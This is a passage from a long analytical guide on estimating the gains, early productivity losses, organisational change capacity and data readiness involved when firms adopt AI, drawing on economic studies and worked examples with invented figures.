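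The multiplier also enlarges any error in the assumption that managers' answers about lacking AI expertise are related to productivity only through AI use. A manager who has never thought seriously about AI would not complain of lacking AI expertise, and may run a less productive plant anyway. The researchers controlled for management practices and staff education. They also looked at workshops that make small custom orders and at single-plant firms, two groups in which the answer made no difference to AI use. Any other link between the answer and productivity should have shown up there. They found no significant link, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out an effect of 6%.

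Even if the 44% is right, it applies to a small and unusual group. McElheran and colleagues calculate that about 3% of plants used more AI only because they had the expertise. These plants were more likely than average to belong to a firm with several plants, but 60% less likely to be highly digitalised and about half as likely to share a site with their headquarters. The researchers suspect that such plants had too little good data and too little support from the rest of the firm. The 44% excludes plants that would have adopted AI anyway because they expected large gains.

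The estimate also changed between drafts. MIT Sloan's *The ‘productivity paradox’ of AI adoption in manufacturing firms*, which drew on an earlier version of the research, put it at about 60 percentage points. An estimator should use 1% to 2% as the central case for industrial AI and keep the larger figure as a warning for plants with poor data.

### How far the adopters recovered

Firms that used AI in 2017 grew faster over the four years to 2021. For each additional standard deviation of AI use, employment grew by 0.8% more, revenue by about 0.5% more and labour productivity by about 0.3% more. McElheran and colleagues present this as the rising part of the J-curve.

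The 0.3% gain makes up for less than a fifth of the roughly 2% that the same 55,000 firms had lost by 2017. The two figures use different measures of productivity, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the average adopter was still below its old level in 2021. The evidence supports a dip that begins to reverse within a few years, but it doesn't show how long firms take to recover fully.

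The evidence has three further limits. The researchers don't know the year in which each firm adopted AI, so they can't say how many months the losses lasted. They could measure growth only for firms that still existed in 2021, so the growth figures leave out any firm that AI helped put out of business. Both surveys took place before ChatGPT was released, so they cover the kind of AI that predicts machine faults or spots defects in photographs.

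Younger firms recovered faster. The researchers report about 2% higher growth in labour productivity for younger firms, but their results imply that the size of the gain depends on age. The extra growth over four years is about 1.1% for a five-year-old firm and 0.3% for a 25-year-old one, the average age in the sample, and it disappears for firms around 46 years old.

### Older plants and abandoned routines

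The losses in 2021 were concentrated in plants at least 25 years old, where the instrumental-variable method gives a TFP loss of about 68%. That estimate is subject to the same cautions as the 44%. The effect on productivity in younger plants was not significant.

Part of the reason is that older plants cut back on practices that had worked. Many factories rely on low-tech routines such as reviewing performance figures with line staff and making sure everybody knows the day's target. After older plants adopted AI, their score for structured management fell by 0.83 of a standard deviation, with the sharpest falls in those two routines. Line workers often notice faults before anyone else, so a plant that drops the reviews loses information that its new system may not replace.

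To estimate how much this mattered, McElheran and colleagues combined the fall with the effect of better management in a field experiment on Indian manufacturers. The lost routines alone would cut TFP by 32%, which they describe as roughly half of the 68%. However, these losses multiply rather than add. A plant that loses 32% of its TFP has 68% left, and must lose 53% of that to reach the 32% that remains after the full 68% loss. On a logarithmic scale, which allows for this, the lost routines explain about 35% of the total. An earlier version of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), from April, put the share at roughly one-third, which is the safer figure to quote.

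### Two claims with the same name

People use "J-curve" for two different claims. Brynjolfsson and colleagues claim that firms are building something valuable that the statistics miss, while McElheran and colleagues claim that many firms actually produce less for a time.

For example, a firm can suffer a real loss of output while an AI system learns to adjust the machines on its production line. The system has to try new settings to find the best ones, and some are worse than the old ones. Managers who don't yet trust the system may also keep the old line running as a backup and pay for both.

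McElheran and colleagues looked for physical signs of such disruption that faulty accounting alone couldn't produce. The clearest is *work-in-progress stock*, the half-finished goods waiting between stages of production. Modern factories try to keep it low so that faults show up quickly. Using the same instrumental variable, the researchers estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use raised it by about $2.9 million. The number of robots rose by about half, and the number of workers fell by about 43%. These results are good evidence that real disruption occurs, but they describe the same 3% of plants, so they can't reliably show how common it is.

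The two claims need different treatment in an estimate. Staff time spent on a redesign is an investment, so the firm can decide how much to spend and budget for it. Disruption is a risk that depends on how the firm manages the change. Either can occur without the other. For example, the logistics company that cleaned up its invoice templates invested heavily for eight weeks, with no reported loss of output.

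### Does generative AI cause a dip?

The evidence on language models is thinner, and much of it shows no effect. Most of the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed saw no effect of AI on labour productivity, which is equally evidence against a large dip and a large gain. They could still have missed a dip of 1% or 2%, or a small gain.

In *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, Rice and Guerrini (2026) looked for the dip in company accounts. They used a language model to read transcripts of 340,361 earnings calls (where managers discuss results with investors) from 2010 to 2025. They counted a company as an adopter once its calls described actual use of AI in two consecutive quarters. They then paired 1,296 adopters with similar non-adopters in the same sector.

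Over the whole period, revenue per employee grew no differently at adopters than at the firms they were paired with. Before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, it grew 1.4 percentage points a year more slowly at adopters. Afterwards it grew 1.6 points faster, though this is only marginally significant, and employment grew 0.7 points more slowly. Rice and Guerrini interpret this as an early J-curve whose rising part may now have begun.

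Their split doesn't show whether generative AI starts with a dip, because they divided the data by calendar date. The later period mixes the first months of new adopters with the third year of companies that adopted in 2020 or 2021, so a recovery among the older adopters could hide a dip among the new ones. Managers may also mention AI on earnings calls long after the work begins, or before it has progressed far.

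The same problem affects *The Innovation Tax* (2026), a study of US banks. In the quarter before a bank first mentioned generative AI in its official filings, its return on assets was about 0.10% below that of similar banks, and in the quarter of the mention it was 0.30% above. The study interprets the earlier decline as the cost of preparing for AI. It is at least as likely that banks started to mention AI when their results improved, since a bank can hardly prepare, adopt and recover within a single quarter.

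Firms that adopt chat assistants and similar tools have little reason to assume they will lose output beyond the hours staff spend learning to use them. A firm that rebuilds a whole department around a language model resembles the factories more closely. The factory figures are the best guide available for such a firm, though they come from a different kind of AI.

### Putting the early loss into the estimate

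The ramp from the first section describes only the gain. To include the early loss, the estimator subtracts three costs from it each month:

net gain = run-rate value × share of the ramp reached − running costs − project work − lost output

*Running costs* are licences and computing. *Project work* is the complementary investment, mostly staff time. *Lost output* comes from the disruption, and it should shrink as staff get used to the system.

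Suppose a system will eventually be worth $100,000 a month. Its value follows the same S-shaped curve as in the example of the failing pilots, with the midpoint in month 18. Running costs are $15,000 a month, and project work costs $60,000 a month for the first year. The department produces $2 million of output a month. At first it loses 2% of that, or $40,000 a month, and the loss shrinks steadily to zero by month 12.

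| Month | Gain | Running costs | Project work | Lost output | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 15 | 60 | 30 | −103 |
| 6 | 5 | 15 | 60 | 20 | −90 |
| 9 | 10 | 15 | 60 | 10 | −75 |
| 12 | 18 | 15 | 60 | 0 | −57 |
| 15 | 32 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| 18 | 50 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 35 |
| 24 | 82 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 67 |

The firm loses money for a year before making its first monthly profit in month 13. Later profits have to make up for those losses before the project has any net value.

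Lost output has to be calculated as a percentage of everything the affected department produces, not of the project's value. At the 1.33% rate, a plant with $30 million of value added a year loses about $400,000 a year. While it lasted, that loss would offset a third of the gain from a project worth $1.2 million a year and all of the gain from one worth $400,000 a year.

The percentage should be higher for older plants that depend on established routines and lower for plants that make a few products in a continuous flow, where McElheran and colleagues found a loss about half as large and not statistically significant. McElheran told MIT Sloan that firms that were already digital "have a much easier ride". In firms with several plants, those without AI did better when their sister plants used it, so an estimate for one site may overstate the loss to the whole firm.

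Any estimate of how long the loss lasts is a guess. Barr puts the costs in the first 12 to 18 months, has the value build up over 24 to 42 months, and describes this timing as calibrated to the J-curve. But the J-curve research has no such figures for a single firm, so they are Barr's assumptions. An estimator should try several durations, such as 6, 12 and 24 months, and check whether the project is still worth doing at the longest.

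Estimators can easily count the same loss twice. If output falls only because staff are in training, the estimate should include either the cost of their hours or the lost output. It should include both only if output falls by more than the missing hours would explain.

### Telling a dip from a failing project

Managers can use the J-curve, in which losses come before gains, to excuse a failing project, because projects that will recover and projects that never will both lose money at first. Suppose half of a firm's projects eventually succeed, and 90% of the successes and 90% of the failures are losing money at month six. A project that is losing money at month six then still has a 50% chance of success.

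Better evidence comes from measures that differ between projects that will succeed and projects that will fail. Suppose people check the system's outputs, and by month six the share they have to correct is falling in 80% of the projects that will succeed but only 30% of those that will fail. If the share is falling, the chance of success rises to about 73%, and if it isn't, the chance drops to about 22%. These percentages are invented, but a firm with records of its past projects can replace them with its own.

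The reasons for the dip suggest what to track:

- **Corrections.** If people correct 40% of outputs in month 2, 30% in month 4 and about 22% in month 6, the share is falling by a quarter every two months and will be under 10% by month 12. If it has stayed near 40%, more time alone is unlikely to help.
- **Finished work.** The loss is an investment only if it produces something. By the planned date the data should be clean, the staff trained and the new process written down and in use. A project that has used up the hours without finishing these has no asset to earn a later gain.
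- **Backups.** Extra stock, duplicate checks and the old system running alongside the new one should all shrink. If they are still growing after several months, staff don't trust the system, and they may be right.
- **Old routines.** Staff should still be reviewing performance figures and still know their targets, unless something has replaced those routines. Losing them can cause a fall in output that has nothing to do with learning the system and won't end by itself.
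- **The next team.** A second team that starts later should have a smaller dip than the first, because the firm has learned from the first one. A dip just as deep suggests that it hasn't.

Comparing the department with a similar one that hasn't started is also worthwhile, because sales can fall for reasons unrelated to the project.

Before the project starts, the firm should write down how deep the loss may go, which month it should begin to shrink, and what level of corrections would make managers stop. In the example above, the firm plans to be losing about $90,000 in month 6 and to break even in month 13. If the loss in month 9 is still $100,000 and corrections haven't fallen, the project is behind plan, and the managers need a specific reason to continue. They can't rely on early losses being normal, because the plan already allowed for them.

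## Assess the firm's capacity to change how it works

A plan that expects losses until month 12 and profits from month 13 assumes that the firm can finish the project work on time. Its ability to do so depends largely on its organisational change capacity. An estimator has to judge this capacity before the project starts, preferably from what the firm has already done rather than what its managers expect.

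### Where the months go

Every AI project raises questions that the people building the system can't settle, such as which records it may read or who is responsible for its mistakes. If nobody is assigned to make these decisions, each one waits for the next meeting of the executives who can. Suppose a project needs twelve such decisions, one after another, and each holds up the work. If the executives meet monthly, a decision waits about two weeks on average, and the twelve delay the project by about six months. If they meet weekly, the total delay is about six weeks.

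In their Stanford study, Pereira and colleagues graded how closely the sponsor, the executive responsible for a project, followed each case. In 58% of cases the sponsor checked progress weekly and cleared obstacles, and in another 29% the firm also made AI adoption a corporate goal. In only 12% did the sponsor hold monthly reviews and wait for others to raise problems.

The study's chip manufacturer, whose technical data was scattered, had several failures at first. Its engineers built AI agents that worked in demonstrations but not in production, and nobody was accountable for getting other departments to use them. The head of AI then took the problem to the chief executive, had adoption written into the company's goals, and found a champion in each department. The system that followed cut the time to gather a customer's data from over 40 hours to under one.

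Disagreement among leaders can delay the start of a project. INSEAD Knowledge, the business school's publication, describes a not-for-profit whose AI enthusiasts and sceptics had such different ideas of what AI does that they could hardly discuss it.

Firms can also waste an attempt by putting AI into a process that doesn't work. The translation company that needed two tries at its recruiting system first assumed that AI would fix a muddled hiring process, and it didn't allow for bias in the screening. Before the second try, it mapped the whole process and looked for the steps that caused the most trouble. The chief executive also took charge of the project instead of leaving it to the head of technology. The time spent on each role fell from three hours to three minutes.

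Leaving the workflow alone doesn't always cause a delay. IET's *The AI revolution may take longer than you think* quotes the economist Avi Goldfarb, who calls a tool that replaces one task in an existing workflow a "point solution". He expects a firm that buys one to do what it has always done, "but a little bit better". Such a firm may get its small gain quickly and never see a larger one, so the estimator should record a low run-rate value rather than a long wait.

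Objections from legal, personnel, risk and compliance departments delay a project most when they come late. For example, a system might take four months to build and need two months of legal review. If the review starts with the build, it adds no time. If it starts when the build is finished, the project takes six months, or eight if the lawyers refuse to let the system read customers' medical details and the firm has to spend two months rebuilding it. The lawyers may well be right to refuse, but the firm would have saved four months by asking them at the start.

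Pereira and colleagues found that these departments were the most common source of resistance, at 35%, ahead of the people who would use the system, at 23%. An executive at a large bank reported spending "almost all of my time on risk and controls". These departments often became supporters once they helped govern the system, or once the firm tied their pay to adoption. Similarly, the Institute for the Future of Work reports from case studies that outcomes were better in organisations that brought personnel, IT, legal and operational leaders together early.

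Even a finished and approved AI system gives a firm no value if staff don't use it. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an organisation's decision to buy a tool from a professional's decision to consult it. It draws on interviews with 16 people in medicine, law, journalism and the public sector in the United States. Interviewees held back because they might be liable for the tool's mistakes, couldn't see how it reached an answer, or found that it changed their workload. One who worked in law pointed out that a defence lawyer can cross-examine an expert about the risk of reoffending but can't cross-examine a score. Some had also seen colleagues warm to AI after using it for a while, especially where the organisation supported it, so this kind of delay can shorten with time.

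Low use also makes the gain harder to detect. If a tool saves its users 8% of their time and a quarter of the department uses it, the department saves 2%, which is hard to spot in its monthly figures. The estimator then has to decide whether use will spread and bring the rest of the value later, or has stopped at a quarter, so the rest won't come. Involving staff seems to help. The Institute for the Future of Work found low uptake and poor returns where employers had excluded employees from decisions. MIT Sloan (2026) describes a healthcare organisation with 141 AI solutions in use, where support for staff who experimented, not better technology, separated the successes from the failures.

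### When one task has to wait for the next

Even a tool that staff use well may add nothing until another team changes too. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2024) model this problem mathematically in *Artificial intelligence adoption and system‐wide change*. The paper's 2021 draft, *AI Adoption and System-Wide Change*, uses the example of a retailer where one person decides what to recommend to each customer and another decides what to keep in stock.

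Without AI, the first person recommends the best-seller to everybody. That is right for a share ρ of customers, and the stock manager can easily keep up because the recommendation never varies. With AI, the first person can recommend the right product to each customer, but whenever that product isn't the best-seller, it is out of stock because the stock manager is still planning for the best-seller.

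The damage depends on how *modular* the firm is, meaning how far each decision pays off without the other. Modularity, *m*, runs from 0 to 1. A right recommendation is worth α by itself, stock that matches the recommendation is worth γ, and getting both right together is worth β, which is more than α and γ combined. Telling the stock manager about an unusual recommendation costs c each time. The expected value of the two decisions is then:

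- without AI: m(ρα + γ) + (1 − m)ρβ
- with AI for recommendations only: m(α + ργ) + (1 − m)ρβ
- with AI and a stock manager who knows what it recommends: m(α + γ) + (1 − m)β − (1 − ρ)c

The table uses invented values: α = 4, γ = 3, β = 10, ρ = 0.6 and c = 1.

| | No AI | AI for recommendations only | AI, with the stock manager informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully modular firm (m = 1) | 5.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 |
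| Fully linked firm (m = 0) | 6.0 | 6.0 | 9.6 |

The modular firm gains about 7% as soon as it installs the AI, but the linked firm gains nothing because the 40% of customers who now get a better recommendation can't buy the product. Once the two people coordinate, the linked firm gains 60%.

Agrawal and colleagues put Amazon nearer the modular end, because a customer may buy an in-stock product even if it isn't ideal. The clothing service Stitch Fix is nearer the linked end. It posts clothes to customers, who send back whatever doesn't suit them, so having the wrong item in stock is worth nothing.

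The model assumes that the AI is always right and that the firm can buy coordination for a small fee. It also leaves out timing. In a real firm, the second team may need months to change its routines, and the linked firm earns nothing from its AI until those routines change. An estimator should therefore ask which other teams have to work differently before the gain can appear, and give change capacity more weight when there are several such teams.

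### What management scores predict in British firms

In *More than just plug and play*, Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether better-managed firms are more likely to use AI. They used an Office for National Statistics survey that asks firms how they deal with problems, how many performance indicators they track and how often they review them, how they set targets, and how they train, promote and manage staff. The answers give each firm a management score between 0 and 1. The researchers compared firms' 2020 scores with their AI use in 2023, so AI use in 2023 can't have raised the scores. Their main sample was 1,292 firms that either used AI or thought it applicable to their business but hadn't tried it.

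After adjusting for size, industry, age, region and labour productivity, they estimated a coefficient of 0.263. A firm with a score of 1 would therefore be 26 percentage points more likely to use AI than a firm with a score of 0, but no two firms are that far apart. A more typical difference of one standard deviation (0.163) corresponds to about 4 percentage points. Roughly a third of the firms in the sample used AI.

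The score is very little help in judging a single firm. It averaged 0.610 among firms that used AI and 0.586 among firms that did not, and the two groups overlap almost completely. The score and all the adjustments together accounted for only about 2% of the variation in AI use.

The score had no significant link with the use of robotics, specialised software or specialised equipment, and its link with cloud computing was less than half as strong as its link with AI. Coyle and colleagues take this as a sign that the score doesn't just identify good firms that adopt every technology. Another explanation they offer is that AI was new in 2023 and the other technologies were not. Poquiz and Nguyen (2026), in *Why AI is not just 'plug and play' for businesses*, add that firms can't yet rely on sellers or other firms to guide them through adopting AI. If AI's newness is the reason, the score's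 link with AI should weaken as the technology matures.

Performance indicators and targets both had a clear link with AI use, while methods of solving problems and managing staff did not. Firms that already measure their work may find it easier to agree across departments on what an AI system is for and whether it is helping. But few seem to measure their use of AI. *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (2025) found that 41% of organisations in software development had published policies on using AI and 45% gave training, but fewer than one in five set and tracked indicators for its use.

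Among firms with several sites, those where only headquarters could approve new products were about 6 percentage points less likely to use AI. This fits the model of the retailer, in which AI is easier to adopt where decisions are loosely connected. However, Coyle and colleagues warn that the difference may only reflect differences between businesses, such as franchises.

The most relevant result for estimating a delay is in an appendix, where Coyle and colleagues compare firms that used AI in regular work with firms that were still testing it. The management score had no significant link with regular use, and the estimate was slightly negative. When they grouped testers and users together and compared them with firms that had done neither, the link was stronger than in the main result. Good management is therefore associated with starting on AI, but these results don't show that it shortens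 the step from a pilot to regular use. They don't rule out an effect either, because some of the testers may have started later. The survey also leaves out financial firms and firms with fewer than ten staff, and Coyle and colleagues didn't measure what firms gained from using AI.

### What 51 successes can't show

The Stanford study follows projects past the pilot, but only those that worked. Between August 2025 and February 2026, Pereira and colleagues held at least one hour-long interview at each of 41 organisations in seven countries, and reviewed internal documents where the firms supplied them. A project qualified only if it was live, had been in steady use for at least three months, had a measured benefit and could be extended to other parts of the business.

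When the researchers asked what had been hardest, 77% of the answers concerned intangible work: managing the change, improving data and redesigning processes. Because that figure includes data work, it doesn't measure change capacity alone. The researchers also counted what had sped projects up and what had slowed them down.

| Sped the project up | Share | Slowed the project down | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
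| Executive sponsorship | 43% | Learning and repeated attempts | 25% |
| Building on an existing system | 32% | Poor data | 21% |
| Users who wanted the tool | 25% | Regulation and compliance | 21% |
| | | Undocumented processes | 21% |

These figures count how often each cause of delay came up, so a regulator's approval and a missing process document count the same even if one took a year and the other a week. Existing systems matter more than people tend to assume. One technology company launched a sales assistant within months because it had already built the underlying platform for customer support, so some apparent agility comes from earlier spending.

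The larger problem is that the study has no failed pilots to compare with the successes. In 87% of the successes, the sponsor at least checked progress weekly. Suppose a quarter of all pilots succeed, as the MIT NANDA figures suggest. If 87% of the failed pilots also had such a sponsor, a pilot with one still has a 25% chance of success, and the sponsor's attention makes no difference. If only 40% of the failed pilots had one, the chance is 42% with an attentive sponsor and 7% without. Nobody can tell from the 51 successes alone which case is closer to the truth.

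The figure of 61% with an earlier failure has the same weakness. Pereira and colleagues found that, wherever they could check, the sponsor of the failed attempt had stayed on to lead the successful one. Such a sponsor plausibly remembers what went wrong, but the sample excludes firms that kept the same sponsor and failed again or gave up.

The people interviewed also knew how their projects had ended, and people tend to credit success to leadership. The translation company comes closest to a fair comparison because the same firm attempted the same task twice. But the team had learned from the first attempt, and the AI models may have improved before the second.

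### Evidence from experiments

Only an experiment can show whether improving a firm's management causes better results. The best known is reported in *Does Management Matter?*, by Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, and is the source of McElheran and colleagues' estimate of what older factories lost when they dropped their management routines. It involved large Indian textile firms, 17 of them according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Impact of Management Consulting on Firm Productivity in India*. Consultants diagnosed the problems at every plant, then helped a randomly chosen group put the recommendations into practice.

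Productivity rose by 17% in the first year at the plants that got this help. The Innovation Growth Lab, which collects trials of this kind, reports that defects fell by about a third, stock fell by about a sixth and annual profit rose by about $325,000 a plant. The consultants estimated that the work would have cost a paying customer about $250,000, so the gain in profit would have covered it within a year. Bloom and colleagues concluded that the firms had not made these changes earlier mainly because they lacked information about them.

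The plants that received only the diagnosis rarely took up the harder practices, such as daily quality meetings or clearly assigned responsibilities. Commissioning a consultant's readiness report is therefore not enough to show that a firm is ready.

Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Do Management Interventions Last?*, returned to the plants nine years after the experiment. The plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but were still well ahead of the comparison group. The firms' most common explanations were that managers had left and directors had no time. A score for change capacity therefore goes out of date, and a firm needs a new one if the person who ran its last reorganisation leaves.

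In the closest experiment on AI, *Mapping AI into Production*, Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) ran a ten-week programme for 515 fast-growing start-ups. Every start-up received access to leading AI models, credits to pay for them and technical training (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*). A randomly chosen group also studied cases of companies that had reorganised their work around AI, while the others attended workshops on general business practice.

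The start-ups that studied the cases found 44% more uses for AI than the others and completed 12% more tasks. They were 18% more likely to win paying customers, and their revenue was 1.9 times as high. All the firms had the same tools, so the difference came from knowing where to use them.

Applying the figure of 1.9 to a typical firm would be misleading, because the revenue gains were largest among the top tenth of start-ups. Start-ups are also the firms least likely to have low change capacity, since they have few old routines to give up and seldom have a legal department to persuade. The experiment is good evidence that not knowing where to use AI holds firms back, but it is weak evidence about how long a bank would take to reorganise once it knew.

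Neither experiment timed an AI project at an established firm. The link between change capacity and how long firms wait for value from AI is based on the interviews, the model and reasonable inference, so any number a modeller puts on it is an assumption.

### Four ways to score a firm

The assessor still needs a score between 0 and 1, and can get the evidence for it in four ways.

| Method | What the assessor learns | Main weakness |
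|---|---|---|
| Management survey | Whether the firm measures its work and sets targets | Says little about a single firm, and didn't separate AI users from testers in Britain |
| Record of past projects | Months planned and months taken | Few projects, and the people who ran them may have left |
| Observed use | Share of staff with a licence who use an existing tool each week | Frequent use doesn't prove a benefit |
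| Executives' own rating | What leaders intend and believe | They want the project approved, and may not see resistance below them |

The firm's record on past projects should count for most because it is the only measure in months. If its last three reorganisations took 50% longer than planned, the next one probably will too, though the overrun may come partly from optimistic planning. Observed software use should count second, since the assessor can get it from login records without asking anybody's opinion. A survey is useful where a firm has no comparable past projects.

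Executives' ratings work best as a check. At one retail company in the Stanford study, senior managers and junior staff accepted AI while middle managers resisted it most. An assessor who interviewed only the senior managers would have scored that company too high. Asking middle managers the same questions separately takes a few hours, and a wide gap between their answers and the executives' suggests that leaders don't know what is happening below them.

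The assessor should use the same method for every firm in a comparison. *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, a review of the data on firms' AI activity, warns that different measures capture different things and can lead to different conclusions.

Published readiness models have many dimensions and elaborate weights but little evidence behind them. Tavantzis, Lambiase and colleagues (2025), in *From Challenge to Change*, note that existing models either neglect the human side of the change or have not been thoroughly tested. In their survey, 105 software practitioners each divided $100 among nine aspects of adopting AI. The top two, training and the design of an AI strategy, received about $15 each, compared with about $11 under an even split. Because the results were this close to even, equal weights are easier to defend than elaborate ones.

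### Scoring two insurers

A simple method is to ask one question about each of the five ways of losing time and score each answer 0, 0.5 or 1. The table applies this method to two invented insurers, Aldwick and Brenton, which both want an AI system to settle routine claims.

| Question | Aldwick | Score | Brenton | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The operations director, weekly | 1 | The heads of claims and IT each think the other does | 0 |
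| Has the firm changed similar work before? | Rebuilt its claims process in 11 months; planned 9 | 1 | Replaced its claims software in 20 months; planned 12 | 0.5 |
| Are legal and personnel staff involved? | Yes, but each answer takes six weeks | 0.5 | Nobody has asked them anything yet | 0.5 (unknown) |
| Do claims staff use the tools they have? | 45% each week | 0.5 | 40% each week | 0.5 |
| Have the neighbouring teams agreed to change? | Payments has, fraud hasn't | 0.5 | Nobody has asked them | 0 |
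| **Average** | | **0.70** | | **0.30** |

Brenton's average score lies between 0.20 and 0.40, depending on whether its legal department turns out to be quick or obstructive. The assessor should report both ends of the range.

The average can also hide an obstacle that stops the whole project. If Brenton fixed the other four problems and still had nobody to make decisions, its average would rise to 0.80 and the project would still be waiting for a meeting. The assessor should therefore report the lowest answer beside the average. Two people should score each firm separately from the same documents. If their scores differ by more than about 0.2, the questions or the evidence need work before anyone uses the scores.

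### Why one success proves little

Both insurers have also used AI before. Last year Aldwick abandoned a customer chatbot after four months. The operations director had run that project too, and wrote down what went wrong. Brenton's marketing department had an AI writing tool in daily use within six weeks and is delighted with it. Rating Brenton above Aldwick because of this latest result would be wrong for the project that matters, because the writing tool needed only one department, no legal review and no change to anybody else's work.

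The most common error in scoring change capacity is rating a firm as capable because its project succeeded. Suppose that capable firms succeed in 40% of difficult projects and less capable firms in 20%, and that the assessor starts out thinking a firm is equally likely to be either. One success raises the probability that the firm is capable from 50% to 67%, while one failure lowers it only to 43%. If the project was easy, so that capable firms succeed 80% of the time and the others 70%, a success raises the probability only to 53%.

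The error gets worse when the assessor uses the score to explain the same success. Barr's 0.92 for JPMorgan Chase rests partly on how quickly its employees took up the bank's AI platform. That speed is fair evidence about the bank's next project, but the score can't also explain why the platform spread quickly, because it already includes the speed. A modeller who scored fifty firms this way would find that high scores went with fast adoption, but that link would be built into the scores.

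The remedy is to score each firm from evidence that predates the project's outcome. For projects that have already finished, a colleague can remove the results from the file before a second person scores it. If the successful firms' scores drop, knowing the results influenced the first scorer.

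## Assess whether the firm's data can be used

A firm that scores well for change capacity can still lack the data its project needs. Aldwick, the better prepared of the two insurers, might settle every question within a week and then wait months for claims records that its new system can read. The estimator has to assess the data separately from change capacity, and do so for each project.

### The data work behind one claims system

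Suppose Aldwick's system has to read a claim for water damage, check it against the customer's policy, and either approve the payment or pass the claim to a person.

The team begins by finding the data. Claim forms are in the claims software, photographs on a shared drive, repair invoices in email and payments in the finance system. The delay comes from working out who looks after each one. For *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 people at nine organisations that develop AI or supply data for it. Teams could explain their own part of the data, but usually no one was responsible for the whole chain. Nine of the 16 worked on vehicles and other safety-critical systems, so the interviews are better evidence of what goes wrong than of how often.

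Next, Aldwick's lawyers have to decide whether the firm may use customers' details to build an AI system, because customers provided them to have their claims settled. Some of these decisions are hard to reverse. Under European data protection law, a customer can demand that a firm delete their record, but deleting it doesn't remove what a trained model has already learned from it. If the lawyers raise this in month five, the team may have to start again.

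Joining the systems is difficult because they may identify the same customer in different ways. If the claims software uses policy numbers and the finance system uses account numbers, a customer with two policies looks like two people. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) reports mismatches of this kind from a study of six companies building AI agents to answer questions from company data. In one example, a book has the code bid_123 in one table and bref_123 in another.

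The team then corrects the records and labels them. A *label* is the right answer attached to a past case, such as "paid correctly" or "should have been refused", and at Aldwick only experienced claims handlers can supply it. An engineer in the vehicle industry told Gopinath and colleagues that automatic checks miss some misplaced road markings and that nobody can inspect every marking. The engineer's team trains a model on all the records and then rechecks those the model fits worst. This finds many errors with little effort, but it misses any mistake that runs through all the records, because the model learns that mistake too.

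The firm can build the system from old records, but to run it, it must connect the system to the claims software so that the system receives each claim as it arrives and can send back a decision. Old claims software may have no way to make this connection, and the IT department may allow changes only a few times a year.

The team has to test the system on cases it kept aside, including rare ones. If one claim in a hundred involves a burst tank in an empty house, a test on 300 claims includes about three, too few to show whether the system handles them correctly. The team then has to collect more of these claims or send them all to a person.

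Monitoring continues after launch, because a new claim form or a changed repair code can make the system's decisions worse without triggering an error message.

The table gives invented figures for the steps before launch.

| Step | Weeks of work | Weeks of waiting | What the team waits for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the data | 2 | 2 | Somebody who knows what each system holds |
| Get permission | 1 | 6 | A legal decision on customers' health details |
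| Join the systems | 4 | 1 | An explanation of the old account numbers |
| Correct and label | 6 | 1 | Claims handlers with time to check files |
| Connect to live systems | 3 | 5 | The IT department's next release date |
| Test | 3 | 1 | Agreement on an acceptable error rate |
| **Total** | **19** | **16** | |

An estimator should ask for working time and waiting time separately, because extra staff can shorten the 19 weeks of work but do little about the 16 weeks of waiting.

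### Labelled history for a predictive model

The data a project needs depends on the kind of AI. A predictive model, such as one that estimates the chance that a claim is fraudulent, learns from past cases with known outcomes. If the model needs 600 confirmed frauds and investigators confirm 25 a month, a firm that has kept no records will need two years to collect them. Cleaning its other data won't shorten that time, because the records it needs don't exist yet.

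Brynjolfsson, Jin and McElheran (2021), in *The Power of Prediction*, tested when predictive models raise productivity. With the US Census Bureau, they surveyed about 30,000 factories on how often each relied on statistical forecasts of things such as demand or production in 2015 and, from memory, in 2010. Almost three-quarters already used them in 2010. Factories that used forecasts were 1% to 3% more productive than similar factories that didn't, which was worth $464,000 to $918,000 in extra sales for the average factory.

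Almost all of the gain went to factories with at least one of three advantages. The table shows how much more productive forecast users were, both with and without each advantage.

| Advantage | Gain with it | Gain without it |
|---|---|---|
| Top tenth for computing equipment | 4.1% | 0.8% |
| Top quarter for share of staff with a degree | 2.9% | 0.5% |
| Production that flows steadily from step to step | 3.1% | 0.1% |

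None of the gains in the last column is statistically different from zero. The difference between the two columns is clearest for steady production and only marginally significant for computing equipment.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no direct measure of the data. Computing equipment is one stand-in, since a factory needs sensors and storage to keep records. Continuous production is another, since a factory that makes the same product all day collects thousands of comparable readings, while a workshop that makes small custom orders collects few. Less than 1% of factories a year switched to continuous production, so a workshop's shortage of comparable data is close to permanent, and an estimator should expect its gain to be smaller rather than delayed.

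The researchers' test for cause and effect gives better evidence that data itself matters. About a quarter of the factories reported that regulators at least partly decided what data the factories collected. Regulators want such data to protect workers and the environment, not to raise output, so the researchers used the requirement as an instrumental variable. Factories subject to it used forecasts more often. With this method, the researchers estimated that each step up in forecasting frequency, such as from yearly to monthly, raised productivity by about 5%, compared with 0.9% in the ordinary comparison.

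Combining that 5% with the difference in use implies that factories under such a requirement were about 1.6% more productive. The 5% may be too high, because better records can help in other ways. For example, the paper mentions a safety campaign at the aluminium company Alcoa that also produced data on how well the equipment was running. But if the extra records raised productivity by either route, collecting them was worthwhile.

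Factories that adopted forecasts between 2010 and 2015 were no more productive than non-users until 2014. By 2016 they had caught up with the early adopters. This looks like a lag, but its length in months can't be calculated because nobody knows which year each factory adopted.

The survey that found these gains counted any statistical forecast, including methods that most factories had used for years. The later survey, in which McElheran and colleagues found losses among factories using AI, covered newer technologies such as machine vision, so the two results may not conflict.

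### The right documents for a language model

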